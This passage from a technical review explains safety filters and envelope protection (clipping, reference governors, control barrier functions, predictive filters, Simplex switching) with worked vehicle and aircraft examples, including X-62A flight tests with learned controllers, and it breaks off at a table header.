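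In one condition, the participant's command went straight to the robot. In the other, software changed the command by the smallest amount needed to ensure the robot could still avoid the walls and obstacles from then on. One group did the unassisted condition first, and the other did the assisted condition first. Each condition began with two minutes of practice. If the robot hit an obstacle, it reappeared at the last goal.

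The assisted robot never collided, and participants finished faster with assistance. They also rated assistance better on all six workload scales, on how safe they felt, and on how accurately the robot followed their actions. All these differences were significant at the 0.001 level except the one for time pressure, which was significant at the 0.05 level.

The paper reports significance levels but no effect sizes, so readers can tell that the improvements are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they were. It compared enforcement only with unaided control, so the results don't show whether enforcement works better than a warning, a force on the joystick or blended control. Participants knew which condition they were in. The software had an exact linear model of the robot, which isn't possible for an aircraft or car, and participants lost only a few seconds when they collided with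 something.

Participants reported more control when the software changed their commands than when it did not, perhaps because a robot that bounces back to the last goal does not feel controlled. This counts against the common objection that a machine which changes people's commands takes control away from them. Chaubey and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, which guided a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages. The software altered the operator's commands near the walls and at the speed limit, and otherwise passed them on unchanged. The five trials show that the method can run on hardware, but they are too few to show much about how reliably it does so.

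Participants who began with assistance were slower when they later drove without it than those who began unaided, even though the assisted group had already practised in the maze. One participant also described taking a shorter, more aggressive route when the software was on.

### Loss of attention and skill

Those findings bear on the main objection to this kind of automation, which is that an operator who only supervises a machine stops paying attention, loses the skill to do the job and then has to take over at the worst moment.

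Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the first part of the objection. They gave participants an expert system to help with a navigation task and then made the system fail. Participants who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They lost less awareness of the situation when they had kept more of the decision for themselves. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to a change from actively working through information to passively watching it.

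Drivers' steering shows a similar effect. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), people in a driving simulator took over from a car that had been driving itself and needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An operator who took that long to recover would have hit the ridge in the previous section's example long before regaining steady control.

Skill fades less evenly than the objection suggests. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Their performance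 seemed to depend on how much attention they paid to the flight while the automation was working.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance and lowered workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the system chose actions as well as analysing information. By that measure, of the methods compared here, warnings harm the operator's attention least, and a machine that flies or drives by itself for hours harms it most.

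Protection can be worth having even if it makes operators careless. Suppose operators make a dangerous error on 10 of every 10,000 trips, and each error causes an accident unless the protection catches it. Protection that catches 95% of errors reduces the accidents from 10 to 0.5. If relying on the protection doubles the errors, there is still only 1 accident. Errors would have to become 20 times as common to cancel the benefit. But when the protection isn't working, operators who rely on it would have 20 accidents where others would have 10. Reliance therefore matters most for systems that fail often or without the operator noticing.

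A second response is to have pilots practise. In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage their pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Hand flying helps with handling but, judging by the work of Casner and colleagues, may do less for mental skills unless pilots also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the usual displays.

### When manual control keeps the operator involved

Envelope protection is a third reply, because the operator keeps doing the task. An F-16 pilot with Auto GCAS flies the whole sortie and may never trigger the system. The pilot has nothing to supervise and gets the same practice as a pilot without it. The same is true of any limit that stays inactive in ordinary use, provided the operator still has to choose the commands and can feel or see their effects.

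The argument fails if operators start using the limit as part of their normal technique. Participants in the maze could push the joystick towards a goal and let the software handle the corners. A driver who lets automatic braking judge every gap in traffic does the same, and gets steadily less practice at judging gaps. A designer can check for this by counting how often the protection intervenes. If it intervenes on one flight in 10,000, operators cannot be depending on it for routine control. If it intervenes several times an hour, either its margins are too wide or the operators have handed it part of the job.

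It also fails when the same software removes cues the operator needs. The pilot of the slowing airliner in the earlier example was in manual control throughout, but at first had nothing to do or feel. In terms of attention, the pilot was closer to supervising than to flying. Restoring the cue, through a force on the stick or a clear trend on the display, would help that pilot more than removing the limit.

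Finally, operators may not use the manual control they have. Airline crews fly most of a journey on autopilot, so envelope protection mostly limits another computer's commands while the pilots supervise. When the pilots take over, the protection can stop them from stalling the aircraft in the first seconds, when they know least about its condition. But they must still work out where they are and what has failed, and these skills had declined most in the pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

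## Computing the permitted command

Continuous enforcement needs a rule that turns each requested command into a permitted one, many times a second. Designers commonly choose among five methods.

| Method | What it needs besides the request | What it guarantees if its model is right | Work at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Fixed upper and lower bounds | The command stays within the bounds | Two comparisons |
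| Reference governor | A model of the machine together with its existing controller | The response to the permitted target stays within the limits | A short search for the largest safe change of target |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safe set, and a model | The machine stays in the safe set | One small optimisation |
| Predictive safety filter | A model, and a small set of states already known to be safe | A safe plan always remains available | An optimisation over a whole sequence of commands |
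| Simplex switching | A model, and a backup controller that engineers have verified | The backup can always recover the machine | A simulated recovery, or a check against a stored safe set |

### Clipping

Clipping replaces a request u_req that lies outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range, as the earlier load-factor formula did. The permitted command u_perm is always in range, but the machine's response may still overshoot the range. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, clipped the load-factor command of the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out new control systems. The limits were 0.2 g and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard enough to request far more than 4 g. The measured load factor went past the limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag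 in the model. Clipping the command to a slightly narrower range would have kept the measured load factor within the limits.

A hard clip has a sharp corner at each bound. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth alternatives, such as u_perm = tanh(u_req) for a range of −1 to 1. These avoid the corner but reduce requests that were already within the bounds. A request of 0.5 becomes 0.46, and a request of 1 becomes 0.76.

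Clipping causes a further problem when the clipped command comes from a controller with an integrator. An integrator adds up the error over time, so even a small persistent error eventually produces a large correction. Suppose the controller's target is 3 g, but a clip on the elevator holds the aircraft at 2.5 g. After four seconds, the integrator has accumulated 2 g-seconds of error. If each g-second adds 5 degrees of elevator, the controller is now commanding 10 degrees more than the clip allows.

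The pilot then relaxes the stick to request 1 g. The error becomes −1.5 g, and the integrator takes 2/1.5, or about 1.3 seconds, to remove the surplus. Until then (ignoring the controller's other terms), the elevator stays at its limit and the aircraft keeps pulling 2.5 g. Engineers call this integrator windup.

The simplest cure is to stop the integrator whenever the command is at its limit and the error would push it further. Another is to feed the clipped amount back:

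dI/dt = K e + (u_perm − u_req)/T

where I is the integrator's contribution to the request, K its gain, e the error and T a short time constant. The last term is zero unless the clip is active. With T at 0.2 seconds, the surplus in the example settles at half a degree, and the elevator leaves its limit within a tenth of a second of the pilot relaxing the stick. The more elaborate methods need the same precaution, because an integrator that never receives the permitted command will wind up against any of them.

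### Reference governors

Many machines already have a controller that brings speed, height or load factor to a target value. A reference governor leaves that controller alone and adjusts the target. At each update it moves from the last permitted target towards the requested one:

r_perm = r_old + κ(r_req − r_old)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. The governor predicts how the machine would respond if the target then stayed constant, and chooses the largest κ for which the response stays within every limit.

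Suppose a load-factor controller overshoots each change of target by 20%. The aircraft is at 1 g, and the pilot requests 2.5 g, which is also the limit. A clip would pass the request unchanged, and the load would peak at 2.8 g. The governor first passes a target of 2.25 g, so the load peaks at 2.5 g. As the response settles, the governor raises the target to 2.5 g.

The governor can always find a permitted target, because the response to the last target was within limits and κ = 0 keeps that target. This holds only if the model is accurate, the starting target is safe and no disturbance is larger than the designer allowed for. If the model is linear, engineers can calculate beforehand which combinations of state and target are safe, so the onboard computer only has to check a list of inequalities. With a nonlinear model, the computer may have to simulate the response for several values of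 κ.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter changes a requested command only as far as is needed to stay in the safe set. One way to build a filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the vehicle approaching a wall, the earlier derivation gave h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would be left over after full braking. The filter requires

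dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With γ at 1 per second, h may fall at up to 10 metres a second when it is 10 metres, at 1 metre a second when it is 1 metre, and not at all when it is zero. A machine that starts in the safe set and obeys this rule never leaves it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind and combined such rules with performance goals in a single optimisation.

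The filter's task at each update is to

minimise (u − u_req)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

For the vehicle, u is the acceleration towards the wall. Distance changes at a rate of −v and speed at a rate of u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

and the rule becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The table gives the results at v = 10 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | A request for +2 m/s² becomes | A request for −2 m/s² becomes |
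|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | +3 m/s² | +2 | −2 |
| 27.5 m | 15 m | +2 m/s² | +2 | −2 |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −1 m/s² | −1 | −2 |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 | −4 |

At 20 metres from the wall, the system replaces a driver's acceleration with gentle braking, but it leaves the command unchanged if the driver is already braking at 2 m/s². With one command and one limit, the optimisation simply clips the command at a bound that depends on the vehicle's state. If the driver keeps the accelerator pressed, the vehicle approaches the wall ever more slowly, moving at about 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres away.

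The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. At 10 metres a second, it first reduces a request for +2 m/s² at a distance of 12.5 + 15/γ metres, which is 42.5 metres for γ = 0.5 and 20 metres for γ = 2. With a very large γ, the filter leaves the driver's commands unchanged almost to the edge of the safe set, then applies full braking at once.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that some filters store a safe set and typically intervene only at its boundary. Their method builds h from how far the set could shrink before its boundary reached the machine's state. A designer can then start from an existing safe set and still adjust how early the filter acts.

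An aircraft has several commands, such as roll rate and load factor, and the filter looks for the permitted combination nearest to the operator's. If the machine's rate of change depends linearly on the commands, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In *BIG-CBF*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on a small wheeled robot that updated its commands every 50 milliseconds. On the robot's own computer, 95% of the solutions took at most 3.86 milliseconds.

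### When no command is permitted

In the wall example, the filter always has a solution. Inside the safe set, h is never negative, so the bound on acceleration is never below −a. Full braking gives an acceleration of −a, so it always satisfies the bound.

That works because h is calculated with the brakes' true maximum deceleration. Suppose the brakes can manage only 3 m/s², but h is calculated with 4. At 10 m/s, the filter commands more braking than the brakes can deliver once the distance falls below 15 metres. By then a collision is already inevitable, because the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop.

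The obvious choice, h = d, fails differently. Its rate of change is −v, which the driver's acceleration cannot immediately alter, so the filter cannot enforce the rule by changing the command. With γ at 1 per second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second does not break the rule until it is less than 10 metres from the wall, 2.5 metres past the point where it needed to start braking. High-order barrier functions address this by also restricting how fast the rate of change may vary, but they can still require more than the actuators can supply.

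Limits can also conflict and leave no solution, as can happen when the earlier car has a lorry close behind it. At 17.5 metres from the wall, the car must brake at 2 m/s² or more. If the lorry makes any braking above 1 m/s² unsafe, no acceleration satisfies both limits. A common fix is to allow violations of the less important limit but penalise them heavily. The filter then always returns a command, but it no longer guarantees that the relaxed limit will be met.

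Designers would rather find such conflicts before the machine moves. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for linear models that show where a solution exists and which conflicts can't be removed by changing constants like γ. When Li and colleagues tried eight ways of generating requests on their robot, the share of filter problems with no solution ranged from zero to 1.42%. At 20 updates a second, the higher figure would mean a failure about every 3.5 seconds, so a real system also needs a rule for what to do when the filter finds no solution.

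### Computing a safe set by reachability analysis

All of this assumes the designer has a formula for h. Without one, reachability analysis can find the safe set numerically by working backwards from the failure states.

The computer divides the possible states into a grid and marks those where the machine has crossed a limit. It then marks every state from which all available commands lead to a marked state within one short time step, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set.

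A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 0.98 metres in the first tenth of a second of full braking, so the first pass marks all distances shorter than that. Looking one second ahead extends the marked region to 8 metres. At 2.5 seconds the region reaches 12.5 metres, the same stopping distance that the formula gives, and further passes add nothing at that speed.

A more refined version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, stores a number at each grid point instead of a mark. The number is the smallest clearance the machine would have from then on if it used its best commands:

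V_new(x) = min( l(x), max over u of V_old(x⁺) )

where l(x) is the clearance at state x, and x⁺ is the state one step later under command u. Where V is zero or more, the state is safe, so V can serve as h.

With 100 grid points for each variable, each extra variable multiplies the work by 100. A vehicle described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points. The simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used has eight variables and would need 10¹⁶ points, which is about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Their model of a small drone has 13 variables and would need 10²⁶ points.

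One solution is to use the smaller, simpler kind of safe set described earlier, but the protection then intervenes sooner. The other is to check safety only for the machine's current state, by predicting its motion while it operates.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of N commands. The first command must be as close as possible to the request, every predicted state must lie inside the envelope, and the last state must lie in a terminal set, a small set of states where the machine is known to be able to stay safe. For a car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is standing still. The filter sends the first command, discards the rest and plans again at the next update.

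The safety guarantee comes from reusing old plans. If the filter had a safe plan at the last update, the rest of that plan is still safe now, and the machine can stay in the terminal set after finishing it. So if the solver runs out of time, the filter can continue the previous plan. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and the filter starts with a safe plan.

Suppose the same car is travelling at 10 metres a second, with updates every tenth of a second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for one update, it covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 metres a second, and then needs another 13.0 metres to stop. The filter therefore allows the request until the wall is about 14 metres away, whereas the barrier function with γ = 1 begins to reduce it at 27.5 metres. The filter leaves the driver free to accelerate for longer, but the braking then starts suddenly and at almost full strength.

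The plan also has to be long enough to bring the car to a halt, which takes 27 steps here. With only ten steps, or one second, the filter could not find a plan ending at a standstill from speeds much above 4 metres a second, so it would forbid higher speeds even on an empty road. A larger terminal set allows a shorter plan, but the designer has to calculate that set beforehand.

In the maze experiment described earlier, Chaubey and colleagues calculated large invariant sets in advance for a linear model of the robot, so the filter had to plan only one step, the minimum. Most of the remaining difficulty came from the obstacles. To stay clear of a rectangle, the robot has to be beyond at least one of its four sides, and the filter must choose which. Five rectangles give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of sides, and ten give about a million. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without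 trying them, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of rectangles.

Nonlinear models also require the solver to find the answer through repeated approximation, and the result satisfies the limits only to within a numerical tolerance. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee for their robot arm approximate.

### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex design avoids optimisation altogether. It pairs a high-performance controller, which engineers may be unable to verify, with a simple backup they have verified. In the form that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives, the rule is

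u_perm = u_req if the state predicted one step ahead lies in the safe set
u_perm = u_backup otherwise.

The safe set here contains the states from which the backup can recover. The computer can check whether the predicted state is in a stored version of this set, or simulate the backup from that state and see whether the system crosses a limit. The term "run-time assurance" covers Simplex and other methods that check and correct commands during operation.

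Simulation suits complicated machines because it examines one path at a time and needs no grid. Hobbs and colleagues add that it copes more easily with changes, since engineers can update the model if the machine becomes heavier, for example, without recalculating a whole safe set. But prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated recovery. A larger stored set shortens the simulation, so designers can reduce the computation done on board by doing more beforehand.

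The main drawback of a switch is that it changes the command abruptly. In the wall example, it replaces +2 m/s² with full braking at −4 m/s² once the car is within about 14 metres of the wall. If the software releases control as soon as the request looks safe again, the next three commands can be −4, +2 and −4, because a slightly slower car has room for one more moment of acceleration. Such chatter wears out actuators and alarms passengers. A latched switch prevents it by keeping the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS on the F-16 uses a latched switch.

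Designers must also decide how late the switch may come. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The fighter in the dive described earlier loses 177 metres of height a second, so this allows a buffer of about 265 metres above the latest recovery height.

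### A gradual switch on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues replaced the switch with a gradual transition in software they call Guardrails. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. The smallest clearance along that path, measured to every limit at once, becomes h. (The software also checks that the turn ends in a safe state.) The permitted command is then

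u_perm = (1 − λ)u_req + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how sharply control passes to the backup. If β is 1, the backup has a 5% share at h = 3, a 61% share at h = 0.5 and complete control at h = 0.

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, as in the example of the post in the road. The guarantee holds here because the pilot's share falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, where the backup alone keeps the aircraft inside. Singletary and colleagues chose this blend over the usual optimisation, which needs the gradient of h, because calculating that gradient takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight variables.

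In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it turned the aircraft away from a geofence, the edge of a permitted area, while the pilot tried to bank towards it. The software kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits throughout, and only the clipped load factor slightly exceeded its limit.

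The flights also revealed drawbacks of the gradual transition. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as λ rose and fell. A sharper transition would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot less control. Near the floor, the software also began to act earlier than necessary. The paper describes the tests as the first of a barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, but 14 tests are too few to estimate a failure rate. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops such software.

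### Learned controllers

These methods take only the machine's state and the request as inputs, so the request can come from a neural network instead of an operator. Filtering a network's requests is useful because engineers often cannot prove what the network will do in every state. Once they have verified the filter, they can replace the network without repeating that work, though Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

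The X-62A has flown with learned controllers since December 2022, under a protection system much like a latched Simplex design. According to The Air Current, this system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the situation still appears to worsen just after a trip, then slowly improves.

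The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flight tests with AI agents in that first month. Engineers could use data from one flight to modify an agent and fly it again within hours, and an official said the safety trips were key to this pace. By the time the aircraft had fought its first mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, in September 2023, the programme had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. During the dogfight, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

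Breaking Defense (2024) cites a video in which DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the dogfighting programme, said the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. The claim covers the agents, the safety trips and the safety pilots together. The laboratory's account does not include how often the trips intervened, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the protection and how much from the agents' training.

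A simulation isolates the filter's contribution better. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in control of a detailed model of the X-62A. The network had learned only to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. When the simulated aircraft headed towards another one, the evasive manoeuvre therefore had to come from the filter. The test covered one type of simulated encounter, but it shows that a filter can supply a response the network was not trained to give.

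Learned controllers have done more in newer flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent, steering by data from an infrared sensor, intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme in April 2026 that tested safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, but it gives no results for those rules.

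### Limits without judgement

A filter enforces only the limits in its software. During some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly while staying within every limit on load, height and position. The software had no limit on angle of attack or pitch, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding both.

A correct intervention can also be harmful in circumstances the limits do not describe. The Auto GCAS requirements that Hobbs and colleagues summarise therefore rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not begin a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. Engineers had to think of these cases themselves, because they could not have derived them from a terrain map and a model of the aircraft.

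Filters also do not normally check whether the machine can still finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most existing filters consider only things such as collisions and road boundaries. A delivery robot could pass all these checks while taking a detour that leaves too little battery to reach its destination. The paper proposes also checking high-level commands to ensure that the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

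The robot study by Li and colleagues measured how often a robot could avoid collisions yet fail to reach its goal. In 3,600 simulated runs, eight methods of generating requests used the same barrier-function filter, and the robot never collided. When the requests simply pointed at the goal, however, the robot reached it in only 68.67% of simulated runs and in 7 of 15 runs on the real robot. The requests came from hand-written rules and planners, not learned controllers, but a filter would treat a learned controller's requests the same way.

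Many of the failures came from obstacles directly in the robot's path. If the request is to drive straight at a post, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe, which is to slow down and then stop. Turning left or right would be a larger change, so the robot waits in front of the post until time runs out. In a simulated scene with several fixed obstacles, the robot never reached the goal with this filter.

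Li and colleagues added a planner to the filter. Twice a second, it compares six simple manoeuvres, such as passing on the left or giving way, and commits to one. The planner raised the success rate to 99.78% in simulation and to 15 out of 15 on the real robot. The filter had a limit active in 9% of updates, down from 63%. The planner's one failure in simulation was a timeout, without a collision, in a corridor scene that the robot had completed every time with the filter alone.

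## Allowing for errors in the model

The guarantees in the previous section hold only for a machine that responds as its model predicts. Take again the vehicle whose filter credits its brakes with 4 m/s² when they deliver only 3. At 10 metres a second it needs 16.7 metres to stop, but the filter may leave full braking until the wall is 12.5 metres away. The vehicle then reaches the wall at

√(10² − 2 × 3 × 12.5) = 5 m/s.

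If the brakes also take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 3 metres before it begins to slow. It then needs a total of 19.7 metres to stop, and hits the wall at about 6.6 metres a second.

### Where model error comes from

Weak brakes and slow brakes are different errors, and they leave different traces in operation.

| Source of error | Example | Sign in operation |
|---|---|---|
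| Wrong parameter | Brakes a quarter weaker than assumed | The response falls short by the same proportion every time |
| Outside disturbance | A gust or a slope | The same command gives different results on different occasions |
| Delay | A slow valve or data link | The right response arrives late, so the error is largest just after the command changes |
| Omitted dynamics | A wing that flexes or a load that swings | Gentle commands work as predicted, but sharp ones cause overshoot or oscillation |
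| Changed machine | Ice, shifted cargo or damage | A response that used to match the model drifts or jumps away from it |

Engineers can often separate two sources of error by varying the conditions. In this example, weak brakes add v²/24 metres to the stopping distance, or 4.2 metres at 10 metres a second and 1 metre at 5. The delay adds 3 metres at the higher speed and 1.5 at the lower. Engineers could therefore work out the size of each error from recorded stops at both speeds. However, a false measurement can also produce any of these patterns.

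Limiting the right quantity can make some errors in the model harmless. If an airliner weighs 10% more than the figure its computers use, its stall speed is about 5% higher than they calculate, but it stalls at the same angle of attack. Unlike a minimum speed, a limit on angle of attack therefore needs no estimate of weight.

### When feedback can correct the error

Feedback corrects many model errors before anyone notices them. Suppose the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres a second. A deceleration of 2 m/s² would stop it in time, so the controller requests that, but the weak brakes deliver only three-quarters of any request. After one second the vehicle is moving at 8.5 metres a second with 15.75 metres left, so it now needs to decelerate at about 2.3 m/s². The controller has measured the shortfall, so it requests 3.1 m/s², and the brakes deliver the required 2.3.

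This works because the controller had braking in reserve. At 12.5 metres the request is already at its maximum of 4 m/s², so measuring the shortfall does not help. The same happens when an aircraft's elevator reaches the end of its travel.

A poor model can therefore go unnoticed for years. Ordinary driving uses a small part of the brakes' capacity, and feedback hides the error until an emergency requires full braking. A barrier function that acts early, with a small value of γ, keeps more braking in reserve than one that intervenes only at the last moment. To find model error, engineers should compare requests with responses in routine operation as well as check whether the machine reached its target.

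### What caution costs

If feedback cannot make up the shortfall, the designer must allow for it in advance. Assuming a deceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² lowers the highest permitted speed at 12.5 metres from 10 to 8.7 m/s, and further allowances lower it more.

| Braking assumed | Delay assumed | Highest speed at 12.5 m from the wall | Distance needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | None | 10 m/s | 12.5 m |
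| 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | 8.9 m/s | 15.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | None | 8.7 m/s | 16.7 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.8 m/s | 19.7 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.3 s | 6.5 m/s | 28 m |

The 3 m/s² limit restricts every vehicle, including those with good brakes. A vehicle that can brake at 4 m/s² but is held to this limit stops about 3 metres short of the wall. Its driver may learn from experience that the limit is stricter than the vehicle needs.

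The size of the margin also depends on how the designer combines errors. If four independent errors could each be as large as 1 metre, a margin of 4 metres covers the worst case. Such errors rarely reach their worst values together, so some designers take the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 2 metres. The smaller margin makes safety only probable, and even that probability no longer holds if the errors share a cause. Cold weather, for example, can make a road slippery and a brake valve slow at the same time.

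### Guarding against every error up to a bound

A robust barrier condition is a filter rule that holds for every error within a stated bound. Let w be the real acceleration towards the wall minus the requested acceleration, and let W be the largest value the designer allows for. The filter's bound on the request becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1) − W

so it calls for W more braking than the basic filter in every state. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the filter needs a deceleration of a + W. If the brakes are rated at 4 m/s² and W is 1, the designer must therefore calculate h with a = 3. A request for full braking then always satisfies the rule.

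The vehicle is guaranteed to stay in this smaller safe set as long as the error never exceeds W. If the error exceeds W, the guarantee no longer holds, though the vehicle may still remain safe if it is well away from the edge at the time.

With γ at 1 per second and the driver holding 10 metres a second, this filter starts braking 30 metres from the wall, compared with 22.5 metres for the basic filter. Part of that extra distance is unnecessary if weak brakes are the only source of error, because they cause no error when nobody is braking. A designer who knows the cause can model the real deceleration as three-quarters of the request, and the filter then starts braking at 26.7 metres.

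Chaubey and colleagues applied the same principle to the safe set itself in their study of joystick control, using a robust controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, some command keeps the machine in the set under any disturbance within the bound. In their peg test, described earlier, the passages left 6.5 millimetres on each side of the peg. If the disturbance bound had required a wider margin, the filter would have treated the passages as closed.

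### Building the bound from measured errors

The size of the bound often matters more than the method that uses it. Li and colleagues, whose BIG-CBF system combines a planner with a barrier-function filter, add up four allowances:

- the distance the robot and an obstacle move relative to each other during the delay between sensing and acting
- the uncertainty in the obstacle's predicted position
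- the difference between the robot's commanded and real movement
- the movement between one command update and the next.

The filter adds the total to a fixed clearance and the radii of the robot and the obstacle. The allowance grows with closing speed. In simulation, the assumed delay was 0.1 seconds, so a robot moving at 0.8 metres a second towards a post needs 8 centimetres for delay. If the obstacle is instead a person walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres a second, the robot needs 20 centimetres.

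The planner uses the same allowances when it chooses a manoeuvre. To test whether this helps, Li and colleagues compared the system with a version that had the same final filter but whose planner used a fixed margin of 30 centimetres.

| Measurement | Planner with fixed margin | Planner with the filter's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: updates with a limit active | 15.6% | 9.1% |
| Simulation: average smallest clearance | 0.52 m | 0.55 m |
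| Simulation: average time to finish | 11.2 s | 11.7 s |
| Real robot: updates with a limit active | 39.3% | 26.9% |
| Real robot: average smallest clearance | 0.24 m | 0.29 m |
| Real robot: average time to finish | 11.8 s | 13.2 s |

Sharing the error estimate reduced the filter's interventions by about two-fifths in simulation and a third on the real robot. It also slowed the robot, partly because the planner made it stop and give way more often. On the real robot, sharing the estimate made operation smoother and increased clearance, but it didn't raise the success rate because both versions completed all 15 runs.

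The absence of collisions in simulation is weaker evidence about the allowances, because all eight methods compared used them. The simulator included delay, sideways slip and imperfect execution of commands, but these were kinds of error the designers had modelled and calibrated. The paper acknowledges that the filter is robust only if the true error in relative position lies within the assumed bound.

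Calibration matters because the real robot's allowance for movement between updates was 7.2 centimetres, nearly three times the 2.5 centimetres in simulation. BIG-CBF's 15 physical runs produced no recorded contact, but a system that makes contact in 18% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 15.

### Limiting the size of a violation

Input-to-state safety is a weaker guarantee that allows the machine to cross a limit, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines barrier functions that provide this guarantee. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires that the set the machine is guaranteed to stay in grow with the disturbance and equal the original safe set when there is none.

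A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a disturbance can reduce h at a rate of up to D beyond what the filter expects. Then

dh/dt ≥ −γh − D

and h cannot fall below −D/γ. At that value, the term −γh equals D and cancels the disturbance. With D at 1 metre a second and γ at 1 per second, the worst violation is 1 metre. Halving the disturbance halves the violation. The designer can also place the enforced limit 1 metre short of the physical one.

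This guarantee does not hold when actuators are limited, because stopping the fall in h may take more force than the machine has. With the weak brakes, D is at most 2.5 metres a second, so h should stay above −2.5 metres. But when the vehicle hits the wall at 5 metres a second, the filter's h is −25/8, or about −3.1 metres, because the filter's command required more than full braking. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) similarly warns that its own version of input-to-state safety may no longer hold if the disturbance is large enough.

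*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on a full-size lorry without a trailer. In every run, the lorry followed the same recorded vehicle, which drove at 16 metres a second and then braked hard. Here h was the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the safe distance at the current speeds, which was 2 metres when both vehicles had stopped.

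An ordinary barrier-function filter kept h above zero in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real lorry. The model assumed that the lorry reached the requested acceleration at once, but the real acceleration lagged behind the request by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues added the recorded gap to the simulation, the filter failed there too, which supports their diagnosis that the lag caused the failures.

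They then added extra braking to the filter to allow for an error of 4.5 m/s². The extra braking could be constant or could weaken as the lorry moved away from the limit. In one setting where it weakens, with both vehicles travelling at 16 m/s, it works out at about 3.2 m/s² when h is zero and 0.4 m/s² when h is 5 metres. The table compares five of the nine settings they tested, with three runs of each.

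| Correction | Lowest h guaranteed | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
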